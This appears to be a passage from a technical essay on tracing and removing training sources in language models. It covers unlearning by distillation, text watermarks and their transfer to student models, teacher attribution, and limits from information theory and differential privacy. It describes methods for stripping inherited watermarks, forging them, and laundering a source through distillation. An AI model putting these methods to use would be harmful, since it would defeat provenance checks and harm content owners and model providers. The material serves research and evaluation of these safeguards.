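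The experiments tested only fine-tuned models, so the benefit of paraphrases may not carry over to pretraining. A developer that trained only on paraphrases and discarded the originals might find the facts easier to remove, but the owner of an original text would find it harder to prove that the developer had used it.

### Distilling a model after suppression

Distillation can pass on a restricted model's abilities to another model while hiding where they came from. Lee and colleagues found that it can also keep unwanted abilities out of the new model.

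They first tested whether correct behaviour is enough to show that an ability has been removed. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a reference model on the English half alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the reference model's on both English and Korean text. Judged by its outputs, it had forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

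In practice a developer has no reference model to imitate. So in the next experiment Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with existing unlearning methods and used the result as the teacher. The procedure had three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability in the original model.
2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train the student to match the suppressed teacher's full probabilities on the original, unlabelled corpus.

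They did the same with a 300-million-parameter model that had learned arithmetic, removing multiplication and division but keeping addition and subtraction. Then they tried to restore the missing abilities with 500 steps of fine-tuning, about eight million tokens in the Korean case. They tested ten learning rates and reported the one that restored the most ability. The distilled students relearned considerably more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen the material.

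The student's unlearning can only be as good as its teacher's. The best suppression method for arithmetic cut accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to about 80%. A weaker method left accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, and the student trained from that teacher resisted relearning less well.

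The student took as many training steps as the original model had in pretraining, so this version saves little computing power compared with starting again, but it does reduce the work of finding the material. To retrain without Korean, a developer has to identify every Korean document in the corpus, whereas the suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data. This difference could matter a great deal when someone has rewritten the restricted material and nobody can find all the copies.

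Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength and *α* sets how much of the teacher to discard. With *α* at 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. Raising *α* makes relearning harder but the repair longer. At 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the original corpus for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

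The results were less impressive on a more realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on two trillion tokens, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. They had the budget to distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of that amount. Even with *α* at 0.25, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.6 it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. UNDO made the unlearning more resistant to relearning, but other methods achieved a similar balance between lasting removal and general ability. The researchers blame the short distillation, which is plausible given the results on small models, but confirming this would require a longer run with a larger budget.

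Distillation probably helps because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and never receives its weights, so knowledge that the teacher still holds but doesn't express has no obvious way to reach the student. However, Mansurov and colleagues' students picked up benchmark answers from a teacher's responses to unrelated medical questions, which shows that outputs can carry more than they appear to, although that teacher had not gone through suppression. Lee and colleagues removed whole abilities, and their experiments don't show whether distillation would also leave behind a single fact or a particular book.

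The steps that remove a source are therefore almost the same as the steps that launder one. A developer under an order to delete a document could skip the suppression, distil its model into a new one, and truthfully say that the new model had never been trained on the document. The new model might still retain all of the old one's knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang's proposal for tainted models would deal with this by presuming that a distilled model inherits the taint unless independent auditors verify the removal. Relearning would be a useful test for those auditors if they also had a clean model for comparison.

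### Knowledge supplied after deployment

Even perfect removal changes only the model's weights. A deployed model also uses whatever is in its prompt, including documents that a user pastes in or a search tool finds. If one of them contains the removed knowledge, the model can use it straight away. Bogen and colleagues cite Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who call this "ununlearning". O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also used such knowledge when they could read the relevant biology abstract.

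A model can expose information about a person that is in neither its training data nor the prompt. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters some public facts about her, such as her address and age, and the model infers something about her health from the records of similar people.

Under a source-based rule, it matters who supplied the document. Many companies connect a model to an index of their own files. If a company removes an article from the model but leaves it in that index, it is still using the article, and can stop by deleting the file. The case is different when a user pastes in her own copy, because the developer never chose to use it. A blogger's retelling in the index is harder to classify, for the same reason as a retelling in the training corpus.

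A content-based rule has to cover all of these cases, so the developer needs to filter the model's inputs and outputs as well as control what it has learned. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, and its developers would probably have to train it on pictures of him. A company could remove every such picture from the image generator's training data and still need to keep some for the filter.

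## Watermarks and whether they survive rewriting and retraining

Membership inference relies on whatever traces a text happened to leave in a model. A company that runs its own model can prepare better evidence by watermarking everything the model writes. The watermark helps against laundering only if it remains detectable after someone rewrites the text or trains another model on it.

### How a green-list watermark works

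Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a design that many later watermarks follow. For each new token, the provider's software takes four steps:

1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a watermark.
2. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, combines the previous token with a secret key.
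3. The software uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share γ of all tokens.
4. It adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

If two synonyms are equally likely and only one is green, then with δ = 2 the model picks the green one about 88% of the time. But if "Obama" has a 99.9% probability after "Barack" and is red, its probability stays above 99%. The watermark therefore builds up where the model has several likely words to choose from.

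Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. For *G* green tokens out of *T*, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

If γ is 0.5, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If it contains 130, *z* is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would pass.

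Suppose someone rewrites the passage and replaces 60% of its tokens. Of the 80 that remain, about 52 are green, and about half of the 120 new ones are green by chance. That makes 112, and *z* falls to about 1.7, which is too low to prove that the text was watermarked. But over 20,000 tokens with the same share of green ones, *z* is about 17. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows only with its square root, so a watermark weakened by rewriting can still be detected if there is enough text.

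This calculation slightly overstates how well the watermark survives. Each list depends on the previous token, so a surviving token loses its mark if the token before it has changed. If the replacements were scattered at random, only 16% of tokens would survive along with the token before them. Then *z* would be about 0.7 for the short passage and 6.8 for the long one.

The formula also assumes that, in unmarked text, each token's colour is independent of the others. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains a green token each time the full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once. This correction matters most in large samples, where even a slight bias can produce a high *z*.

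Watermarks are now common in commercial models. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, which picks each token through a knockout tournament between candidates, with pseudo-random scores deciding the winners. Anthropic has signed an EU code of practice and committed to marking text from Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company applies the marks worldwide.

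Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check these marks because the companies keep the detectors and keys private. Android Authority quotes Anthropic's warning that its key can show only the likelihood that Claude partly wrote a text. The test also works poorly on short samples, and Anthropic marks factual passages less heavily. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry the mark even if a person drafted it and Claude only tidied it up or translated it.

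### Radioactivity

A student model trained on watermarked text learns to prefer some of the same green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured this effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had Llama-2 write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text.

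The ordinary detector works badly on the student's output. The green lists after different tokens are unrelated, so the student can learn to favor green tokens only after contexts that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore looked at contexts that the teacher often produces. If they had the student's weights, they fed the student the teacher's watermarked text and checked which tokens it predicted at each point. Otherwise, they gave the student the teacher's prompts and scored only the tokens in its answers that followed these common contexts.

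The table shows the smallest share of watermarked training text that could be detected. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the student had not trained on the teacher's text.

| Access to the student | Provider kept the answers it sold to the developer | Provider doesn't know which answers the developer used |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% watermarked, p < 10⁻³⁰ | 5% watermarked, p < 10⁻⁵ |
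| Text only | 1% watermarked, p < 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% watermarked, p < 10⁻⁵ |

The last column is more realistic when a developer has used resellers or false accounts. It's still a large improvement on membership inference, which requires the provider to know the exact training text.

These p-values depend on which text is scored. When Sander and colleagues skipped some of their rules against scoring repeated text, the text-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a student that had not been trained on watermarked text. One reason is that the prompts contained watermarked text, which a model may repeat in its answer. With the full rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a student.

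The number of previous tokens that determine each green list also affects how easily the watermark can be detected in the student. The average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one previous token but about 0.04 with four, even though all the training text was watermarked and the watermark was about as easy to detect in the text itself. A longer context rarely repeats, so the student sees few examples of any one list.

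Further training weakens the watermark but doesn't necessarily remove it. When 10% of the training text was watermarked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written conversations raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence of the watermark, but this developer wasn't trying to defeat it.

### Students that try to lose the mark

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a more determined developer. The teacher model, GLM-4-9b-chat, generated 200,000 questions and answers with either a green-list watermark or SynthID-Text. The student models were Llama-7b and Llama-3.2-1b.

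The researchers tested three treatments, two applied to the training data and one to the finished student. The first was ordinary paraphrasing. The second was paraphrasing designed to counteract the watermark, which they had partly inferred from a trained student. The third corrected the student's choice of words as it wrote. The table shows results for Llama-7b on 30,000 tokens of output, with watermarks based on one previous token. MT-Bench rates written answers out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before it learned from the teacher.

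| Treatment | Green list, p-value | Green list, MT-Bench | SynthID, p-value | SynthID, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Correction during writing | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |

Even ordinary paraphrasing erased 44% of the student's gains from the green-list teacher and 74% of its gains from the SynthID teacher, although the student's multiple-choice scores fell less. The paraphrasing model probably wrote less well than the teacher, and a better one might do less damage. Paraphrasing the dataset also took about 32 hours on eight processors. Correcting the student after training caused almost no loss of quality and required under four hours of preparation.

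Some of the green-list mark appears to survive the correction, although Pan and colleagues conclude that the correction thoroughly eliminates inherited watermarks. In their results, the p-value fell from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000. The corresponding *z* rose from 1.3 to 2.2, almost exactly as expected from a small, constant excess of green tokens. If the trend continued, *z* would reach 4 at about 95,000 tokens, and Pan and colleagues scored up to a million tokens in other tests. A stronger correction might remove the rest of the mark, but it would change more of the student's words.

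The correction also leaves the student's weights unchanged. If the developer publishes those weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, anyone can run the model without the correction and test it with the stronger method Sander and colleagues used. A developer who keeps the model behind an API has a much better chance of hiding the mark.

In some of Pan and colleagues' tests, the students inherited almost no watermark to remove. SynthID left no detectable trace in a million tokens of student output when it depended on the two previous tokens, and neither watermark did when it depended on three. However, *TextSeal* (2026) found clear transfer even with watermarks that depended on three tokens. It trained a Qwen model on another model's reasoning about 5,000 mathematical problems, and SynthID and two other watermarks all passed to the student. The results probably differ because *TextSeal* had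 the student's weights, while Pan and colleagues prompted their students with general web text and examined only the students' output.

Using several teachers also dilutes each mark. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from a green-list teacher and a SynthID teacher. On 10,000 tokens, the p-value for the green-list mark rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹. The *z*-score roughly halved, so about four times as many tokens should restore it. But with many teachers, the provider would need much more output to detect its mark, and a developer could dilute the marks by accident by buying from several companies.

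### Fingerprints designed for students to learn

Ordinary watermarks pass to students as a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed one to transfer as well as possible. The provider runs a small stand-in for the unknown student alongside the teacher. Instead of giving every green token the same bonus, it changes the score of token *t* in proportion to

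$$q_t\,(g_t-L),$$

where *q*<sub>t</sub> is the probability the stand-in gives to the token, *g*<sub>t</sub> is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and *L* is the total probability of all green tokens. If *L* is 0.5, a green token with probability 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2, while one with probability 0.01 gets only 0.005. This avoids pushing the teacher towards odd words and concentrates on choices that a student is more likely to pick up.

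On school mathematics problems, the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same level of teacher accuracy. The method also beat the ordinary green list on dialogue and code, and it worked when the student's architecture differed from the stand-in's. But a p-value of 0.01 isn't strong enough evidence for a public accusation if a provider is testing hundreds of models. Stronger fingerprints reduce the teacher's accuracy further. At one setting, the teacher solved only 52% of the problems, compared with 47% for a green list that was also very strong.

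A provider could use such fingerprints only on suspected distillers, but the student would then probably train on a mix of marked and unmarked answers. Xu and colleagues found that both methods weakened as the share of marked answers fell.

A fingerprint can also be a habit instead of a preference for certain tokens. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama teacher distinctive ways of interacting with users and trained 63 students on its answers. Students based on Gemma reproduced the habits at about 89% of the teacher's rate, but those based on Qwen did so at only 45%. Such a fingerprint should depend less on exact wording, but the developer who collects the answers may also notice a habit that a classifier can recognise.

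*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a student model can acquire a watermark without seeing any of the teacher's writing. The teacher only graded the student's answers, and its scores slightly favoured certain answer formats and problem-solving methods. This is relevant to Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Continued training weakened the watermark but left it detectable, and deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

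### Tracing a teacher without a watermark

None of these marks helps if a model learned from unmarked answers. Investigators then have to look for the teacher's natural style. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) framed the problem as picking a student's teacher from a list of candidates, and questioned whether simply comparing their outputs would be enough.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect each candidate teacher's answers to a set of public questions, then measure how much better the student predicts them than its earlier version did:

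$$\text{score} = \text{loss}_{\text{earlier}} - \text{loss}_{\text{student}}.$$

Suppose the student's loss fell from 1.2 to 0.8 on teacher A's answers and from 0.7 to 0.6 on teacher B's. A is the more likely teacher, because the loss fell four times as much on its answers. The loss is still lower on B's answers, perhaps because B writes plainly.

The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the researchers trained. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models that were openly distilled from it. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

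When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers of the teacher model, R1, without its reasoning, they identified none of the seven models correctly. A provider that hides its model's reasoning to discourage distillation may therefore make distillation harder to prove.

Identifying a student's teacher is also much easier when the real teacher is among the candidates. To test whether any candidate was the teacher, Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to lead the next by a minimum margin. They calibrated this margin on some teachers and tested it on another, then removed the real teacher from the list. For five of the 19 students, the method wrongly named one of the remaining models. It made no such errors when the calibration had included students of the same teacher, but an investigator can't usually arrange that.

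Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model whose training is not public. DeepSeek-R1, released between QwQ's preview and final versions, came first among the candidates. This is a good reason to investigate, though the researchers describe such results as preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such findings. R1 is openly available, so a connection with it wouldn't by itself show that Alibaba broke any terms.

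An investigator may have neither the student's probabilities nor an earlier version of it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses only recurring sentence patterns in the student's current outputs. The paper reports that a teacher's patterns survive later preference training and reinforcement learning, and its method does not have to name a teacher. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. It adds unrelated reference models to the comparison, since two models may give similar answers only because the task is easy or their training data overlapped.

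All these methods detect resemblance, which can have an indirect cause. If Inkling writes like Claude, it may have learned the style from Kimi's answers.

### The theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand*

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark could resist every attempt to remove it. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to withstand specified changes, such as light editing. They proved that a strong watermark is impossible if two assumptions hold:

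- **Quality can be judged.** The attacker can tell whether a new answer is at least as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- **Small changes reach most good answers.** A random small change preserves quality reasonably often, and a series of such changes can lead from the original to almost any other good answer without taking too long.

The proof models the attack as a random walk. The attacker makes a small change to the answer, keeps it if the answer is still good enough, and repeats. After enough steps, the result hardly depends on the original answer. It doesn't depend on the secret key either, because the attacker never had it. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked answers would therefore flag the result only about 1% of the time.

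The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark the provider used, and the new answer doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. If the prompt asks for an essay, a different essay that would earn the same grade is enough. The attack fails when a question has only one acceptable answer, because the attacker has no other answer to switch to, but a provider can't watermark such an answer anyway.

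Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three watermarks in news text written by Llama-2. The average *z* for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the averages for the other two also fell below the usual threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These quality scores cover only the texts from which the researchers removed the mark, so they don't show how often an attempt fails.

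*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) re-examines the theorem and sets out its formal conditions. The walk must settle into the same long-run distribution from any starting point above the quality threshold. This demanding condition fails if the good answers form separate groups with only bad answers between them, because a walk that rejects bad answers can never leave its group.

#### Prose

The assumptions are most plausible for ordinary prose. There are many good cover letters for the same job, and someone could turn one into another a phrase at a time. A language model can judge their quality fairly well, and Zhang and colleagues expect these judgments to improve as models do.

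Factual writing is harder because changing a date or dosage can make a paragraph false without making it less fluent, and the judge needs the facts to detect the error. A summary of a court ruling also has far fewer acceptable versions than an essay on justice.

#### Code

Attackers can check rewritten code more reliably than rewritten prose, because running tests shows whether the program still works and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Tests can still miss security flaws.

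The second assumption is weaker because changing one symbol often breaks a program, and moving from one algorithm to another usually requires many changes at once. Small edits can alter comments, names and layout, but a walk made only of such edits would stay close to the original program. Larger edits might get around this, since a language model can rewrite a whole function in one step.

The provider has little room to hide a watermark in code. In a standard loop, each token almost determines the next, so a green-list bonus hardly changes which tokens the model picks. However, Xu and colleagues did get fingerprints to pass to student models through short programs. A long program with many comments and freely chosen names would leave more room for a watermark than a short function.

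#### Reasoning traces

An attacker can easily check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a reasoning trace can contain a bad argument and still end in the right answer. Changing one step may also make later steps wrong. Training a student model requires sound steps, so checking the answer isn't enough.

On the other hand, the same problem often has several valid solutions, and each can be worded in many ways. Traces are also long, which gives a watermark many tokens and helps explain the strong transfer in *TextSeal*. An attacker who could reliably check each step would probably satisfy both assumptions, but this requires a good judge of reasoning, which the developer may lack.

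#### From one answer to a training set

The theorem concerns how well an answer responds to its prompt, but a distiller cares about how much a student learns from it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing the teacher's answers preserved their meaning but removed much of their value for training.

The amount of work also matters, and the theorem doesn't give the number of steps a particular text needs. If each answer took 100 small changes, removing the watermark from the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure would require 1.6 billion changes, each followed by a quality check. A developer would probably choose a quicker method and accept a faint remaining mark, which a provider might detect with enough output.

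The theorem is a good reason not to trust a watermark to stop a determined person from disguising one essay. It is less informative about a developer who wants millions of useful answers at low cost. Zhang and colleagues also accept that weak watermarks have uses, such as keeping generated text out of training data, which works as long as most people who publish generated text don't bother to remove the mark.

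### Inherited and imitated marks

Someone can also imitate a watermark, rather than remove it, to make text appear to come from the wrong source. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can learn a teacher model's watermark from a student model that has inherited it, then reproduce it in another model's text. In tests with Llama models of between one and eight billion parameters, detectors attributed text with the imitated watermark to the teacher, and strengthening the imitation caused no noticeable loss of quality. Radioactivity, the transfer of a watermark to models trained on watermarked text, therefore helps others forge a provider's watermark as well as helping the provider detect distillation.

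A low p-value shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Suppose a provider finds its watermark in a rival's model with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. The rival may have distilled the provider's model through false accounts. It may also have bought conversations from a customer, or trained on web pages that people had polished with the provider's model. It may have distilled another model that had inherited the watermark, without knowing where that model's training data came from. Or someone could have published text with a forged watermark, hoping the rival would collect it and be blamed. The watermark test can't distinguish between these cases, and only some of them involve a breach by the rival.

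Public detectors would let the accused company check the evidence, but they may also help forgers test their work. Cryptographic signatures could in principle prevent forgery. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a watermark can be publicly checkable, hard to forge and resistant to specified edits if the necessary components exist. These include a function that reliably gives an edited item the same short description as the original, and a watermark that can hold both that description and a signature. Short passages of text have little room for a description or a signature.

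A provider can make its evidence more specific by keeping a record of the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. If the rival's model shows the mark much more strongly on those answers than on similar ones sent to other customers, the mark is less likely to have come from general web contamination. Using a separate key for each group of accounts could narrow the source further, though each key would then mark less text. The provider would still need payment records, network logs or the rival's own training files to prove who controlled the accounts or whether their owners had resold the answers.

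## The argument that source-based safeguards cannot be robust

The failures of filters, membership tests and watermarks suggest a general argument:

1. Provenance is not visible in content.
2. If content does carry a trace of its source, some transformation can remove it.
3. That transformation keeps most of the content's value.
4. Records kept outside the content fail at the first link in the chain that nobody controls.

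Therefore no source-based safeguard holds against a capable evader.

The claim about visibility is correct if it means that a file's content alone can never establish where the file came from, as Skala's identical files show. Generated text makes the problem worse. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) points out that a search engine keeps track of where its results came from but a generative model doesn't, so a company that uses generated code has no easy way to check whether the code copies someone else's.

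But enforcement rarely needs certainty. Bibas found copying in 2,243 of the Ross memo questions by comparing texts, and Anthropic traced accounts through payment details without examining any student model. A provider can also add a watermark so that its text carries evidence of its source. The argument therefore depends on whether destroying such evidence is practical for an evader.

### How much information about the source survives

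Information theory sets a limit on what any detector can recover. Let *S* be the source of a text, *X* the text itself and *Y* a rewritten version. The mutual information *I*(*S*; *X*) measures, in bits, how much seeing *X* reduces uncertainty about *S*. If whoever rewrites the text works only from *X* and doesn't go back to the source, then

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;X).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Further processing can preserve or destroy information about the source, but it can't add any.

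Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a restricted archive or an open one, so its source is worth exactly one bit. A noisy process passes on this label but flips it 10% of the time. For an error rate *e*, the information that remains is

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

A label with a 10% error rate carries 0.53 bits of information. If the label then goes through a second process with the same error rate, it ends up wrong when exactly one of the two processes flips it. This happens 18% of the time and leaves 0.32 bits. After ten such steps, the error rate is about 45% and the label carries less than 0.01 bits.

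The inequality sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that an evader can always remove a trace. Some transformations lose no information. For example, anyone with the public file can undo the exclusive-or in the Monolith program.

Even a weak trace can be useful if many texts share a source. After the ten noisy steps, a guess about one text is right about 55% of the time. If 1,000 texts all came from the same archive and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. Dataset inference and long-text watermark tests work for the same reason. An evader can defeat the vote by making the errors systematic, for example by rewriting every text in a way that destroys the same clue.

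A test that fails to find information about the source also doesn't show that the information is gone. When Li and colleagues searched for a hidden rewriting style, they recovered some information that was already in the model but that the owner had missed by testing with the original wording.

### Whether value can survive without the trace

Anyone can remove a trace by deleting the text, so the evader's problem is to remove the trace while keeping the text's value.

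The same limit applies to value. If *V* is whatever the evader wants from the text, such as the answers to a set of questions, then *I*(*V*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*V*; *X*). A capable rewriting model can add value from its own knowledge, but that value didn't come from the restricted text.

Robustness therefore depends on whether the trace and the value are in the same part of the material. If the trace is in a header that nobody reads, an evader can delete it without losing any value. If anyone who knows *V* can work out *S*, no transformation can keep all of the value and hide the source. Most material falls between these extremes.

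Facts are usually easy to separate from their source. The boiling point of ethanol is equally useful in any wording, so an evader can rewrite a chemistry handbook and lose little. An owner can respond by planting false facts that make copying traceable. Mapmakers have long added invented streets to catch copiers, and Reddit's test post worked in a similar way. An invented fact survives paraphrase because the rewriter doesn't know it is false. To remove it, an evader would have to keep only facts that another source confirms, and would lose whatever was exclusive to the original. However, planted facts also mislead honest readers.

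Combinations of facts can also identify their source. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes how researchers found the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous data by matching them with the public voter register. Others identified Netflix subscribers from films they had also rated elsewhere. Dwork and Roth conclude that data can't be fully anonymised and remain useful. The people who released these records tried to remove the link to each person, but the details that made the data valuable also made each record unique. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that transformations always keep most of the value.

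**Style** is both a trace of the source and what makes the text valuable. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT imitates Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The passage isn't in the novel, but readers can recognise McCarthy's style. If someone rewrote it until they couldn't, it would no longer suit a customer who wanted something like McCarthy. However, copyright doesn't protect style, so there is often no rule to enforce in the case where the trace is hardest to remove. Liang and Lu report critics' complaint that style is often the main source of value in creative work, and the reply that owning a style would give an author control over too much of what others write. A recognisable style also doesn't show which book a model learned it from, or whether it learned from an imitator.

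Capabilities are harder to classify. A working program is useful whoever taught the model to write it, which suggests that the source should be easy to hide. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, the difficulty depended on when they removed the teacher's watermark. The student lost much of what it had gained from the teacher when they paraphrased the training data, but almost nothing when they instead corrected its choice of words after training.

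The rewriting model's own ability also limits the laundering of capabilities. The model has to understand a difficult proof to rewrite it without introducing errors, and a developer with a model that capable has less need of the teacher. This limit is weaker for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In Zhang and colleagues' watermark theorem, the attacker needs only an answer of equal quality, not one with the same meaning.

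The claim about value therefore holds for common facts and often for capabilities, but not for style or for records that are valuable because they are unique.

### Differential privacy

Some safeguards limit how much a source can influence the model, so they don't depend on a trace. The data-processing inequality then helps the defender, because if the model contains little information about a document, nobody can recover more by processing the model's outputs.

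Differential privacy, which Cohen used for his clean-room guarantee, is the best-developed safeguard of this kind. For a training method *M* and any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, it requires that for every set *R* of possible results

$$\Pr[M(D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R].$$

*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists immunity to post-processing among the basic properties of differential privacy. To prove it, let *f* be anything that someone does to the finished model, such as fine-tuning it on other data or distilling it. Each outcome of *f* has the same probability as the set of models that would lead to it. The definition of differential privacy limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of that set, so the same limit applies to the outcome. If *f* involves random choices, the limit holds for each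 choice and therefore for the average over them.

This guarantee holds no matter how clever the processing is or what else the person doing it knows, as long as they don't go back to the protected records.

With ε = 0.5, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.65. If the model names anchovies 4% of the time without having seen any page about the chef's sauce, adding one page could raise this to at most 6.6%. If ten pages contain the story, the factors multiply to *e*<sup>5</sup>, about 148. Since 148 times 4% is far more than 100%, the guarantee puts no useful limit on how likely the model is to reveal the ingredient.

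The same factor of 148 matters much less for exact wording. A model that never saw the article is so unlikely to write its first paragraph by chance that multiplying the probability by 148 still leaves it tiny. Differential privacy can therefore protect the article's wording when the training data contains a moderate number of copies, even where it no longer protects the fact.

Dwork and Roth regard the treatment of facts as intended. If a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance may become more expensive, but this would have happened whether or not that smoker took part, so the study hasn't leaked anything about the smoker in particular. This reasoning works for a source-based rule that leaves facts unrestricted, but not for one that also covers retellings, unless the developer finds all the retellings and protects them together as one record.

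Google has trained a language model this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a model with one billion parameters and an ε of at most 2, with a tiny additional allowance for failure. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If only one sequence contains a fact, the model essentially hasn't learned it, but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally state it. The researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from its training text and found no sign that it could produce the next 50.

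Protecting each sequence separately does little to protect a book. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 sequences, so the limit for the whole novel would be *e*<sup>254</sup>, which is too high to matter in practice. Sinha and McKenna suggest protecting all of a user's data together when it clearly belongs to particular users. A developer could similarly protect everything from one publisher, but that would require more noise, and the noise already used left VaultGemma performing about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

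Differential privacy also works only if the trainer chooses to use it. It stops a customer from recovering a protected record by distilling the model, but a developer who wants to benefit from the record can train without adding noise.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues proposed a guarantee designed for copyright. For each copyrighted work *C*, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to *C*. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every work *C* and every possible output *y*,

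$$p(y\mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing something close to a particular poem, and *k* is 10, the protected model's chance is at most about one in a billion.

A developer can build such a model by dividing the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and training a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised text half the time, and the two models behave identically the rest of the time. Neither model ever outputs the other's text, so the combined model gives both texts a probability of zero and keeps the shared behaviour.

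A guarantee about outputs is easier to provide and requires no added noise, but it limits only what the model writes. The weights can still contain the entire training corpus, which would completely violate differential privacy, so the guarantee offers no protection once somebody has the weights.

Cohen shows that the guarantee can also fail without access to the weights. It covers one answer at a time, and over *n* answers the factor can grow to 2<sup>*nk*</sup>. Even with *k* at 0.1, that is 2<sup>100</sup> after 1,000 answers. He constructs a model that satisfies the definition for any *k* above zero, yet lets a user recover the whole training set by asking enough questions. Distillers ask millions of questions, so this is a serious weakness against them.

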